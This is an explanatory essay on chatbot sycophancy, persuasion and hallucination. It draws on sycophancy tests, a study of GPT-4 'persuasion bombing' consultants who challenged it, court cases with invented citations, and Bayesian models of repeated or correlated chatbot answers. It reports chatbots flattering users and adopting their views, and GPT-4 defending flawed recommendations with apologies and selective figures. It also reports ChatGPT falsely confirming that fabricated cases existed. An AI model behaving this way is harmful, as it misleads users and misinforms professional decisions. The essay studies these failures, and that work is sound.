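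Rates like these also depend on small details of the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) checked the design of *SycEval* on three small open models. Some of *SycEval*'s objections only said that the chatbot was wrong, while others named the answer the user preferred. The models adopted that answer 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often when the objection named it. Moving a formatting instruction from the objection into the question made one model give way more often and another less often, on the same questions. A chatbot that gives way in 15 per cent of cases on one test is therefore not necessarily firmer than one that gives way in 60 per cent on another.

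A user who asks "Are you sure?" leaves the chatbot to reconsider, but one who adds "I think it's £90 million" also gives it an answer to switch to. Yao and colleagues found that when an objection named an alternative, most of the fully trained models gave up answers they had strongly favoured almost as readily as answers they had barely favoured. A model that was weighing the objection as evidence would have kept its strongest answers more often. Chatbots can also defend their own mistakes, so a refusal to change an answer does not prove it right.

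### Whether newer chatbots do it less

Later models have been much less likely than early ones to accept plain falsehoods. In an experiment reported by Financial Express, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) presented seven models with 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated some of them up to 50 times in the same conversation. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first, but had accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. Over the whole experiment, the rate at which models affirmed false statements ranged from 12.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 to about 0.08 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

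Someone defending a valuation gives reasons, unlike someone who just repeats that a square has five sides, and the question has no answer that a model could have memorized. Fanous and colleagues tested chatbots of roughly the same generation as the better ones in that experiment and found that they gave way far more often when the user supplied arguments and citations. Yao and colleagues also cite research in which repeated pushback, over as many as 25 turns, overturned more answers than a single objection did.

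The results for opinions are less encouraging. Yang and colleagues tested three small but fairly recent models, whose final versions sided with the user's stated view on politics, philosophy and language research more than 90 per cent of the time. A model that ignored the user's view would agree with it about 50 per cent of the time. Training after the preference stage did not reliably reduce this tendency. In one model, OLMo 3, the largest increase came from the last stage, which rewards answers a computer can check and has no obvious connection with pleasing users.

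These scores may not hold for the chatbots in use in late 2026. The newest commercial model among them is GPT-5.1, from 2025, which Batista and Griffiths tested on a three-round puzzle. The numbers from Fanous and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues are out of date. They show that the tendency existed in widely used chatbots and in small open models, but not how much of it remains. There is good evidence that it has shrunk for simple facts, but only weak evidence that it has shrunk for the disputed judgments that professionals bring to a chatbot.

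### Agreeing, flattering and doing as asked

A chatbot agrees with a user when it accepts her claim, even in a dry tone: "Yes, £90 million is still reasonable." It flatters her when it praises her or protects her feelings, which it can do while contradicting her: "You were right to come back to this, and a careful valuer would now say £67.5 million." Agreement threatens the valuation more directly, but flattery may still do harm if it makes her trust the next answer too much.

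Frantzi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a chatbot's position from the effect of its accommodation in an experiment with 616 people. Most of them spoke with GPT-4o by voice for about ten minutes on whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. With some participants, the model was instructed to maintain one of these positions, and their opinions moved toward it. In nearly every conversation, the model also softened its disagreements or avoided really challenging the speaker. This accommodation had no measurable link with changes of opinion, though it affected how people experienced the conversation. Because it occurred in almost every conversation, the researchers had little to compare it with and could have missed an effect.

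When a chatbot writes the strongest case for £90 million because the analyst asked for it, it is following her instructions, not agreeing with her or flattering her, and it need not have misled her about anything. Kim's "no-deal" plan was an example of this. ChatGPT's verdict on Dela Torre's lawyer was closer to agreement, if the insurer has described it accurately.

The sycophancy tests described here measure whether a model adopts or protects the user's view. They do not count arguments written on request, because the user has not asked for the model's own view. Training could therefore remove all sycophancy and still leave a chatbot willing to write one argument after another for the same conclusion. It would tell the analyst that the company is worth £67.5 million whenever she asked for its value, but would still write a new case for £90 million whenever she requested one.

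## Why checking a chatbot's answer inside the chat often fails

The newcomer in the valuation example took the chatbot's multiple of twelve without checking it. Suppose she had tried to check it by asking, "Are you sure about twelve? Can you back that up?" Only the list of recent sales could show her that nine is more accurate, and her question doesn't give the chatbot that list. The chatbot may write a longer defence of twelve or, if she asks for sources, name sales that never took place. She would then have more text in favour of twelve and still not know what such companies sell for.

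When a chatbot checks its own figure, it draws on the same training as before and on a conversation that already contains its first answer and the reasons for it, whereas a colleague would start from her own memory and spreadsheet. If the chatbot learned a wrong multiple in training, it will probably repeat it. A user who asks "Can you back that up?" is requesting only reasons in favour of twelve, which the chatbot can supply whether or not twelve is right.

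Some checks made in a chat do bring in new evidence. A chatbot that searches the web can return a link to a company's accounts, and one that runs calculations can catch its own multiplication errors. But the link helps the analyst only if she leaves the chat to read the accounts herself.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Steven Randazzo, a doctoral candidate at the University of Warwick, and colleagues from Harvard, MIT and Warwick studied exchanges of this kind in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Their subjects were consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), who used OpenAI's GPT-4 on a business problem. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the consultants analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, picked out those in which a consultant tried to validate what GPT-4 had written,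 and sorted the persuasive tactics in its replies. State of AI, an online digest of research for businesses, lists three kinds of validation attempt: checking a fact, pointing out an inconsistency, and pushing back with an alternative.

GPT-4 usually answered a challenge by arguing for its original recommendation. The researchers grouped its tactics under Aristotle's appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. To seem credible, it apologised for errors while treating them as minor, laid out its calculations, or blamed the consultant ("it seems you did not provide any financial data"). To appeal to logic, it gave comparisons and precise-looking figures, all chosen to fit its original recommendation. To appeal to emotion, it echoed the consultant's wording, used "we", and offered praise such as "You are correct in your assessment".

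GPT-4's replies also changed as a consultant persisted. According to Walsh, it first added more statistics and information. If pushed further, it apologized, flattered the consultant and promised greater effort, but didn't change its conclusion. After that it mixed all three kinds of appeal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' own article, adds that the volume of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their expert judgment. The researchers call this sequence "persuasion bombing".

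The apology is probably the easiest of these tactics to misread. When a junior colleague says, "Sorry, I missed that," he has usually gone back to the figures and is about to change something. A chatbot can say sorry without changing its figures. The analyst might read, "You're right to raise cancellations, and I should have mentioned them. Allowing for that risk, twelve remains appropriate." The reply concedes her point but leaves the valuation unchanged. If she came to the chat with one specific worry, she may still feel that the chatbot has dealt with it.

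### How many consultants there were

Accounts of the study differ on its size. Walsh reports 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* also reports 244 and adds that the consultants made 132 attempts to validate an answer.

These numbers most likely mean that 244 consultants did the task with GPT-4, 72 of them challenged it at least once, and those 72 made 132 attempts. A companion study by a largely overlapping team supports this reading. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* reports that the study followed 244 junior associates and consultants at BCG, who also used GPT-4 to choose among three brands of a fictional company. The prompt count supports it too, because 4,339 prompts come to about 18 each for 244 people, a believable number for a working session, whereas 72 people would have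 had to write about 60 each.

If that is right, about 30 per cent of the consultants tried to validate anything, and those who did tried fewer than twice on average. So the multi-step escalation must come from a minority of the chats, unless a single attempt could span many messages. Skills4Good AI also claims that all 132 attempts led to escalation and none to correction. That claim calls for caution because the company sells a course in checking AI output, and because such a uniform result would be surprising when GPT-4's replies are partly random. It is safer to conclude only that GPT-4 often defended its answers.

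### Objections to the study

Stephen Downes, a Canadian commentator on learning and technology, objected that the researchers classified the replies with a scheme borrowed from the ancient Greeks, that GPT-4 dates from 2023, and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer (Downes, 2026). He wrote that a student who believed in her own analysis might also defend it against a professor. He added that language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer, as their makers designed them to do.

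The objection to the Greek categories of persuasion doesn't affect the main finding, which is about whether the recommendation changed. That doesn't depend on whether a paragraph counts as an appeal to logic or to credibility.

His doubt about the correct answer is more serious, because a chatbot that defends a sound recommendation is doing nothing wrong. In the companion study, the researchers had one answer in mind, since they scored each consultant's memo partly on whether it recommended the right brand. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes a difficult brand strategy case in the original BCG experiment, in which participants had to reconcile spreadsheet data with subtle clues in interview notes. A chatbot that read only the spreadsheet could recommend the wrong brand and support it with consistent figures. Still, an investment recommendation is a judgment, and defending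 the second-best brand is not as plainly wrong as agreeing that a square has five sides.

According to State of AI, the researchers deliberately chose a task beyond what GPT-4 could do well. This suited their aim of seeing what happens when a person challenges a bad answer, but it means the study can't show how often people meet resistance when they question a chatbot in ordinary work, where more of the answers are right.

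Downes's remark about imitation explains the result more simply than the researchers do. Hila Lifshitz, one of them, told Walsh that the logic of systems like GPT-4 "is designed for adoption and stickiness", but transcripts of GPT-4's answers can't show what OpenAI was trying to achieve when it trained the model. If people who must validate a conclusion usually write a justification, a model trained on their writing will do the same, even if nobody planned it. Either way, the consultant wanted GPT-4 to find out whether its answer was right, and it responded as if she had asked it to justify the answer.

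The strongest objection to the claim that chatbots defend their errors when challenged is that the evidence still comes mainly from an older model, GPT-4. Developers have retrained and replaced their chatbots many times since 2023, and a later model may concede more readily or find its own mistakes more often. The nearest recent work, *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), audited five models in conversations where people wanted information or advice and had not asked to be persuaded. It compared the persuasive techniques in the models' replies with those in people's replies on the same topics on Reddit. The mixture of techniques differed, which the researchers suggest may help explain why users find chatbots persuasive yet regard them as impartial. But the study examined everyday advice, not what a chatbot writes after an expert has caught it in an error.

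Nor does the study settle how much harm the replies did. Randazzo told Walsh that users end up persuaded, or "simply beaten down enough", but Walsh gives no count of consultants who dropped a correct objection. The companion study has some indirect evidence. It sorted the consultants by how they worked:

- 60 per cent worked with GPT-4 at every stage, questioning its suggestions and sometimes pushing back
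- 27 per cent handed over almost the whole task
- 14 per cent kept control of the analysis and asked GPT-4 only for specific help.

The last group made the most accurate recommendations. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one member who asked GPT-4 for the formula for a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Because GPT-4 didn't do the calculation, an error in how it read the data could not have affected the result. The consultants who argued with GPT-4 throughout were less accurate, although they did more of what companies mean by human oversight. But nobody assigned the consultants to these groups, so the careful ones may have been better analysts who would have chosen the right brand with or without GPT-4.

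### Why a chatbot gives way to one user and resists another

GPT-4's tendency to defend its answers seems to contradict the research on sycophancy, in which chatbots often abandoned correct answers as soon as a user disagreed. A professional who has read both might reasonably ask whether a chatbot will give in when challenged or try to persuade them that it is right.

Differences in what the users typed explain much of the contradiction. The models that Gupta and colleagues tested switched to a user's answer far more often when the objection named it. A consultant who writes "Can you justify this?" names no other brand. The only recommendation in the conversation is the one GPT-4 has already made, so going along with her request means defending that recommendation.

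In the valuation example, if the newcomer writes "Can you justify twelve?", the chatbot may defend the number with three paragraphs on subscription revenue. If she writes "I think it should be nine", it may reply "Good point, nine is more realistic". In neither case has it looked up what anyone paid for a similar company, and it might also have said "Good point" to fifteen. The second reply happens to be right, but she would be unwise to trust it more than the first.

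This explanation is incomplete, because the researchers also counted pushing back with an alternative as a validation attempt, and GPT-4 reportedly defended its answer then too. Answer length may be part of the reason. Most sycophancy tests use questions with short answers, so a model can reverse its answer by changing one letter or number. GPT-4 had already written out a case for one of three brands, and changing its recommendation would have meant discarding most of that text. The two fields also score different things, so a reply that praises the consultant's objection but keeps the original brand could count as giving way when rated on tone but not when rated on its recommendation. A cleaner test would give many people the same wrong recommendation, have half ask for proof and half name a different brand, and count how often the recommendation changed.

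Both habits can help someone who has already reached a conclusion defend it. Suppose the analyst who promised her client £90 million asks the chatbot for a valuation and gets £88 million. She asks whether it is sure, and it produces more reasons. If it had replied £67.5 million, she would probably have objected and named £90 million, giving the chatbot a figure to move towards. Her response depends on whether she likes the answer, so her questions tend to push the conversation towards £90 million in both cases. She may also remember the exchange as thorough checking, because she challenged the chatbot every time.

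### Requests for sources that do not exist

A careful user may skip the argument and ask for sources instead. This is a better request because she can look up a source, but it fails if she takes the reply itself as proof that the source exists.

When a lawyer searches a legal database for a precedent that does not exist, the empty result is a warning that the argument may have no support. A chatbot that answers without searching can instead hallucinate a case, inventing the names of two parties, a court, a volume number and a year. In *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier*, a New York appeal decision, Fisher (2026) explains that the details of an invented case look familiar to a lawyer but lead to a different case, or to none. The decision also quotes a California court's explanation that developers design these models to maximise the chance of giving an answer, so the models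 are more likely to give a wrong answer than to reply "I don't know".

The first widely known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight, and one of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find precedents that would keep the lawsuit from being dismissed. Several of the cases it gave him did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and it said yes. When he asked whether the others were fake, it said they were real and that he could find them in reputable legal databases.

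Schwartz was right to ask whether the cases were real, but he asked ChatGPT, which had produced them. A program that could generate a convincing judgment by a federal appeals court could also generate a false confirmation that the judgment was real. After Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases, the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to supply copies, and they filed text that had also come from ChatGPT. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and, as Cohen (2025) notes in *Ader v Ader*, made the lawyers write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

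Courts in many countries have since faced the same problem. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. Its total can't measure how often lawyers are careless, though people sometimes use it that way. It leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and filings that lawyers prepared with a chatbot and checked properly. The total might also grow because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fakes, even if lawyers were becoming more careful.

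### Lawyers who defended invented cases with more of them

Many lawyers accused of citing invented cases double down, according to Above the Law, a news site for the legal profession. Some respond with filings that contain new hallucinations, even though after Mata they had every reason to check each line.

*Ader v Ader* is a case of this kind. Jason Ader defaulted on a $13 million loan that his late father had guaranteed, and his mother, as executor of the estate, sued him for refusing to repay the estate. His lawyer's brief cited a nonexistent case and included several false quotations. When the other side pointed this out, the lawyer replied that the quotations were paraphrases that had accidentally ended up in quotation marks. Cohen, the trial judge, didn't believe this, partly because the supposed paraphrases contained square brackets and the words "citation omitted", which a writer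 needs only when quoting.

The estate asked for sanctions. The lawyer had promised the court that he would make "every effort" to avoid a repeat, but his brief opposing the sanctions contained more than twice as many errors. Four of its citations were to sources that did not exist, seven quotations did not appear in the cases he cited, and three cases did not support the points he cited them for. In the same brief he "vehemently" denied having used "unvetted" AI, but according to Cohen he had, and he used it again for this brief.

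Under questioning, the lawyer admitted that AI had produced the false material in both briefs. He said he had brought in extra staff, who assured him that every quotation was accurate, and that he had checked that the cases existed but had not verified each quotation. He had also spotted one invented citation in a draft and told his team to remove it, but it stayed in. His account is hard to reconcile with the four citations that led to no case. If it is partly true, though, his check was real but too narrow, because a case can exist without containing the quoted words, and can contain them without supporting the argument. Cohen ordered the lawyer and his client to pay the estate's costs of dealing with the false material, and had the decision sent to disciplinary bodies in New York and New Jersey.

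Jean LeTennier defaulted on a mortgage, and in 2018 a bank began proceedings to take his property in upstate New York. He argued that the bank had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. The trial court rejected this argument, and so did an appeal court in 2020. He repeated it in at least seven further motions, and the trial judge warned him more than once that he was wasting the court's time.

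When the dispute returned to the appeal court, LeTennier's lawyer filed an opening brief that cited six cases that do not exist. After the bank's lawyers pointed this out, LeTennier's side called the citations formatting errors and promised corrections, then opposed the bank's request for sanctions with more invented cases. In their next brief, they admitted that citing fictitious cases was "a serious error" but corrected none of them. Two later letters to the court contained still more. Fisher counted at least 23 fabricated cases in five filings, more than half of them cited after the bank had raised the problem. Some were in a motion that had already won LeTennier some relief, although the decision doesn't say whether they helped.

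At the hearing in October 2025, the lawyer told the court that the citations didn't matter to the main issues, and the court replied, "They are important to us," according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. He reluctantly conceded that he had used AI, but insisted that he had checked his papers and estimated that 90 per cent of his citations were accurate. The court fined him $7,500 and LeTennier $2,500. Half of the total was for the invented cases and half was for bringing a baseless appeal, which the court would have rejected even if every citation had been real.

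LeTennier fits the pattern of repeated argument generation better than Jason Ader does. He held one position for years, courts refuted it, and AI supplied new legal authority for it. But he had been just as persistent before any invented cases appeared in his papers, and Fisher describes the misuse of AI as an escalation of conduct already under way. It is also unclear who used the AI. Metadata in many of the documents pointed to a program in LeTennier's name, and his lawyer seemed unfamiliar with some of the papers he had signed.

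Mata is the only one of these cases with a known exchange in which a lawyer asked the chatbot to confirm its own citations. The two later decisions don't record how the lawyers used AI to check anything, but they show that knowing about hallucinations, and even being accused of filing hallucinated citations, did not make these lawyers open the cases they cited.

### Real cases with the wrong meaning

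A search will expose an invented case because it finds nothing, but it may not reveal that a real case has been misdescribed. LeTennier's papers also cited *Wells Fargo Bank v Erobobo*, a real decision, for the rule that a foreclosure is void if the lender's trust was not properly formed. The court had held the opposite. Anyone who searched for the name would have found the case in the right court and year, and might have stopped there. Similarly, the chatbot may point the analyst to a real sale of a software company but misreport the price, or leave out that the buyer also got a building.

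Fisher writes that AI tools misstate the holdings of real cases "often in favor of the user supplying the query", and cites three earlier decisions in which judges noticed the same thing. This would be sycophancy that is hard to spot, since the chatbot would be misstating the source while appearing only to report it. The tests in which chatbots adopt a user's opinion make this plausible. But judges see only what lawyers file, and a lawyer whose chatbot wrongly reported that a case went against his client would leave that case out of the brief. Even a chatbot that erred equally in both directions would therefore seem to judges to favour its user.

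## Why many arguments for one conclusion can carry little evidence

An analyst who asks a chatbot to defend a figure of £90 million may get five paragraphs supporting it. To judge how much they should change her confidence in the figure, she has to compare the chance that the chatbot would write them if the figure were right with the chance if it were wrong.

### How far one argument should move a belief

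That comparison is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, is simplest when one writes the belief as odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 4 multiplies the odds by four, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

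Suppose the analyst, after hearing the finance director, reasonably gives her £90 million figure a 20 per cent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. She asks a chatbot to make the case for the figure. The chatbot is so fluent that it produces a persuasive case 95 per cent of the time when such a figure is right and 90 per cent of the time when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so one persuasive argument should raise the probability from 20 per cent to just under 21. Five independent arguments should multiply her odds by 1.31, which raises the probability to about 25 per cent.

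If she instead gives each argument a ratio of 3, five arguments multiply her odds by 243, and she ends up 98 per cent sure.

If a human colleague could build a persuasive case for 60 per cent of sound figures but only 20 per cent of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 3 would be sensible for a persuasive case from that colleague. People tend to run out of respectable reasons for a bad position, a limit on wishful belief that Kunda described, so readers have good reason to treat a strong argument as a sign of a strong position. They lose that reason when a chatbot argues almost equally well for sound and unsound figures, even though its paragraphs look the same as the colleague's.

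On these numbers, the analyst would learn much more if the chatbot failed to produce a persuasive argument. It fails 5 per cent of the time when the figure is right and 10 per cent of the time when it is wrong, so a failure halves the odds that the figure is right. She would need about thirteen persuasive arguments to restore those odds.

The rates of 95 and 90 per cent are illustrative, and the real ones depend on the reader as well as the chatbot. A patent specialist may find most bad arguments about patents unpersuasive, so an argument that does persuade her is stronger evidence. Treating the five arguments as independent tends to overstate their combined evidence. For example, subscription revenue, customer loyalty and predictable cash flow as reasons to pay more for a software company all depend largely on customers staying.

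### Asking until the answer is yes

Instead of asking for arguments, the analyst might ask the chatbot whether her figure still holds, and ask again each time it says no. Suppose the chatbot endorses a false claim 15 per cent of the time and a true one 60 per cent of the time. If it agrees on the first try, the ratio is 60/15, or 4, and her belief should rise from 20 to 50 per cent.

But if the figure is wrong and she is willing to ask ten times, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80 per cent. Suppose the yes comes on the tenth try. Each refusal has a ratio of 40/85, because the chatbot refuses to endorse 40 per cent of true claims and 85 per cent of false ones. The ratio for the whole sequence is:

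(0.40/0.85)^9 × (0.60/0.15) ≈ 1/220

So the ten answers together count about 220 to 1 against her figure, even though the latest one supports it. What she should believe depends on which answers she counts:

| What she counts | Likelihood ratio | Her belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final yes | 4 | 50% |
| The fact that it agreed at least once in ten tries | 1.25 | 24% |
| Nine refusals and then a yes | 1/220 | 0.1% |

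The middle row would apply to a client who hears that the chatbot eventually agreed and knows that the analyst was prepared to ask ten times. If the chatbot refuses once and then agrees, the two answers together still favour the figure by almost 2 to 1. If it refuses twice before agreeing, the three answers together count slightly against the figure.

### When repeated answers share the same mistakes

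Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the answers are independent, meaning that even if we knew whether the claim was true, one answer wouldn't help us predict the next. Ten answers from one chatbot aren't independent, because the same model writes all of them. Within a single conversation, the analyst's objections may also make the chatbot more likely to say yes whether or not her figure is right, which would move the ratio for a yes back towards 1.

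Models tend to give the same answer when asked again, even in separate conversations. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), researchers had a model recommend a political party to each of 6,022 survey respondents, then repeated the exercise. The model chose the same party 85 per cent of the time. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models predicted how individuals would vote, Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of voters, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 per cent.

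A model that repeats an answer may still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results from 53 graduate students who put difficult multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's models fifty times each. In 77 per cent of the question runs, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time, and in 48 per cent of those runs that answer was wrong. More consistent answers were more often right for every model and test, but the link was weak. Some of the questions may have had faulty answer keys, and GPT-4.1 is an older model that does not reason at length before it answers. Reasoning may not fix this, though. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning cut the number of different answers to a set of mathematics problems from 522 to 339, and that two wrong answers to the same problem became more likely to match.

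The analyst could ask other companies' chatbots, but they often make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got the same legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. Better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate ones had more errors in common.

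*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent answers a set of correlated ones is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of answers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, ten answers provide as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones, and adding more answers can never raise that above 3.3. At the correlation of 0.77 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, three chatbots provide as much evidence as about 1.2 independent ones.

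Correlation also changes the earlier calculation about the tenth try. Suppose the chatbot still endorses 15 per cent of false claims and 60 per cent of true ones on average, but its readiness to agree varies from claim to claim, so that two answers about the same claim have a correlation of 0.3. (The figures below assume this readiness follows a beta distribution, a common choice for probabilities that vary.) The analyst's chance of getting a yes to a false claim within ten tries drops from 80 to 49 per cent, because the chatbot will refuse some false claims almost every time. Nine refusals followed by a yes now count only about 3 to 1 against her figure. Ten yeses in a row would favour it by about 33 to 1, compared with more than a million to 1 if the answers were independent.

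The ratio of 220 to 1 is therefore far too strong for a real chatbot, but the answers are still evidence in the same direction. With the new numbers, nine refusals and one yes should lower the analyst's probability from 20 per cent to 8 per cent.

### Stopping when the result suits

Statisticians have long worried about researchers who check their results after each new observation and stop when they like the results. They call this sampling to a foregone conclusion. A researcher who does this with a conventional significance test, and is willing to continue forever, will eventually find a result that looks significant even if the effect does not exist.

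The likelihood ratio doesn't have this weakness if the researcher counts all the data. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) explains that the decision to stop depends only on the observations so far. Given those observations, stopping is just as likely whether the claim is true or false, so the stopping rule multiplies both halves of the ratio by the same factor and cancels out. The analyst's nine refusals and one yes would have been the same evidence if she had planned from the start to ask exactly ten times, so her error is failing to count the refusals.

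A theorem named after the mathematician Jean Ville limits the risk of being misled when the analyst counts every answer. Suppose her figure is wrong, and she keeps asking until all the answers together favour it by 20 to 1. If she has the ratios right, her chance of ever reaching that total is at most 1 in 20, however long she continues. If she instead stops at the first yes, she has an 80 per cent chance of getting one within ten independent tries and is certain to get one eventually.

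It is hard to get the ratios right. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) describes a case in which a person can again sample to a foregone conclusion. The data fall midway between two hypotheses, so the ratio swings widely between favoring one and favoring the other. Someone who insists that one of the two must be true can stop when the ratio favors the one she wants. An analyst would have a similar problem if she assumed that the chatbot's answers depended on the company's value when they actually depended on how she worded the question. According to *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017), some starting assumptions popular in psychology also cause trouble when researchers decide as they go along whether to collect more data.

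Rewording a question until it produces the desired answer is a form of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses of the same data and reporting the one that gave the desired result. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) measured how easily this happens with language models. They gave 20 models 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair from one person on consecutive days, and asked which day had fewer calories. Nobody had received any treatment between the two days, so the models should have chosen the later day about half the time. A higher share could be used to claim that a diet had worked. Thomas and colleagues tried eleven set-ups, which differed in wording, examples and technical settings, and counted a false result whenever a model chose the later day at least 53 per cent of the time.

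Of the 18 models that gave usable answers, 15 produced a false result under at least one set-up. The threshold was lenient, since a fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31 per cent of the time. Only two of the 44 false results reached 59 per cent, the level Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. Many of the 44 may therefore have been luck, but a person who tries eleven prompts and reports the best one is selecting for lucky results. When Thomas and colleagues ran the same set-ups on the next model released, 32 of the 44 false results disappeared. Someone who instead reran the best prompt on the original model might well have got the same answer and mistaken that for confirmation.

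### Examples made to fit the user's guess

A chatbot's agreement is some evidence for a claim if the chatbot agrees with true claims more often than false ones. Batista and Griffiths analysed examples made to fit a user's hypothesis. These examples provide no evidence for the hypothesis, but they can mislead even a user who applies Bayes' rule correctly.

In a small example, a hundred people see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to guess the rule behind them. Each thinks it 80 per cent likely that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and 20 per cent likely that it is "any even numbers". Batista and Griffiths assume that the probability of people stating a hypothesis equals their belief in it, so 80 people state the narrow rule and 20 the broad one. The chatbot then shows each person a new triplet that fits the stated rule. All 80 see numbers rising by two. If a tenth of random even triplets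 rise by two, two of the other 20 people also see such a triplet. These 82 people become about 98 per cent sure of the narrow rule. The remaining 18 see a triplet that breaks the narrow rule, so they reject it.

Averaged over all hundred people, belief in the narrow rule is still 80 per cent. It would be 80 per cent whichever rule was correct, because the chatbot's choice of triplets did not depend on the correct rule. If the broad rule was correct, triplets drawn from it would have shown about 90 of the hundred people that the narrow rule was wrong.

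Batista and Griffiths prove that the same thing happens with any set of hypotheses. If p(h | d₀) is the user's belief in a hypothesis h after her first evidence, d₀, and d₁ is the chatbot's example, then:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The average covers every hypothesis she might have stated and every example the chatbot might have produced. The two sides are equal because the chatbot picks its examples with the same probabilities that she expects, so on average she learns nothing from them. But someone who keeps stating the same guess keeps receiving examples that fit it, and grows steadily more certain. The proof depends on people sometimes stating a hypothesis they think less likely. If all hundred people had stated the hypothesis they thought most likely, they would all have finished 98 per cent sure of the narrow rule, and the average would have risen without any evidence to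 support the increase.

In an experiment with GPT-5.1, 29.5 per cent of people who saw random examples found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who used the default chatbot. The 557 participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely their guess was to be right. Between the first round and the last, the average rating fell by 56.8 points with random examples and rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot. Because that rise was small, the chatbot did harm mainly by failing to challenge wrong guesses, whereas random examples made people doubt them. Most people who saw random examples still didn't find the rule, but many realised that their guess was wrong.

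In the group with random examples, 16.1 per cent dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the group whose chatbot had instructions to confirm every guess. Confused people may have been the most likely to leave, which would make the success rate with random examples look too high. But dropout probably doesn't explain the whole difference in success rates. Even if a sixth of the random-examples group had left and all of them would have failed, about 25 per cent would still have found the rule, four times the rate with the default chatbot.

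The artificial task is a bigger reason for caution. Participants spent about five minutes on a puzzle with nothing at stake, and they could not choose their own triplets to test. The random examples also came from a list that the researchers knew fit the true rule, and nobody can give such a list to an analyst valuing a company.

### Whether knowing about the bias protects the user

A user who knew that every example came from her own guess could ignore them all, because their likelihood ratio would be 1. Usually she knows only that the chatbot may be flattering her. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used simulated conversations to test whether knowing this is enough to protect her from false confidence. They wanted to explain cases in which people became dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs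 after long chats, but their model would apply equally well to a valuation.

The simulated user starts out giving each of two claims a 50 per cent chance of being the true one. In each of 100 rounds she states an opinion, and the chatbot sees two facts that she cannot, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial reply reports one of them at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever statement best supports the opinion she just stated, even if the statement is false. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all, ran 10,000 conversations at each level, and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim.

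A user who assumes that the chatbot is impartial almost never becomes confident in a false conclusion when it really is impartial. When every reply is sycophantic, she does so half the time, because her first opinion determines her final one. The risk is measurably higher even when only one reply in ten is sycophantic. Forbidding the chatbot to state falsehoods lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, since the chatbot can still choose which true facts to mention.

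Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but has to work out from the conversation how often this one does it. Her risk is much lower than the uninformed user's at every rate of sycophancy. Even so, it is higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies are sycophantic. It falls again above that range, because constant agreement makes the sycophancy easy to recognise. When the chatbot agrees with her only some of the time, she has more trouble telling whether it is flattering her or she is right. If the chatbot is also limited to true facts, the flattery is even harder to detect, and in this model she is misled more often than when it can invent facts.

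Knowing how the chatbot behaves therefore helps a great deal. A user who starts at even odds needs a combined likelihood ratio of 99 to become 99 per cent sure. If she understands the chatbot as well as the informed user does, then by Ville's theorem a false claim will reach that ratio in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. For the trusting user, the risk rises to one in two. But Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny increase in risk would affect many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

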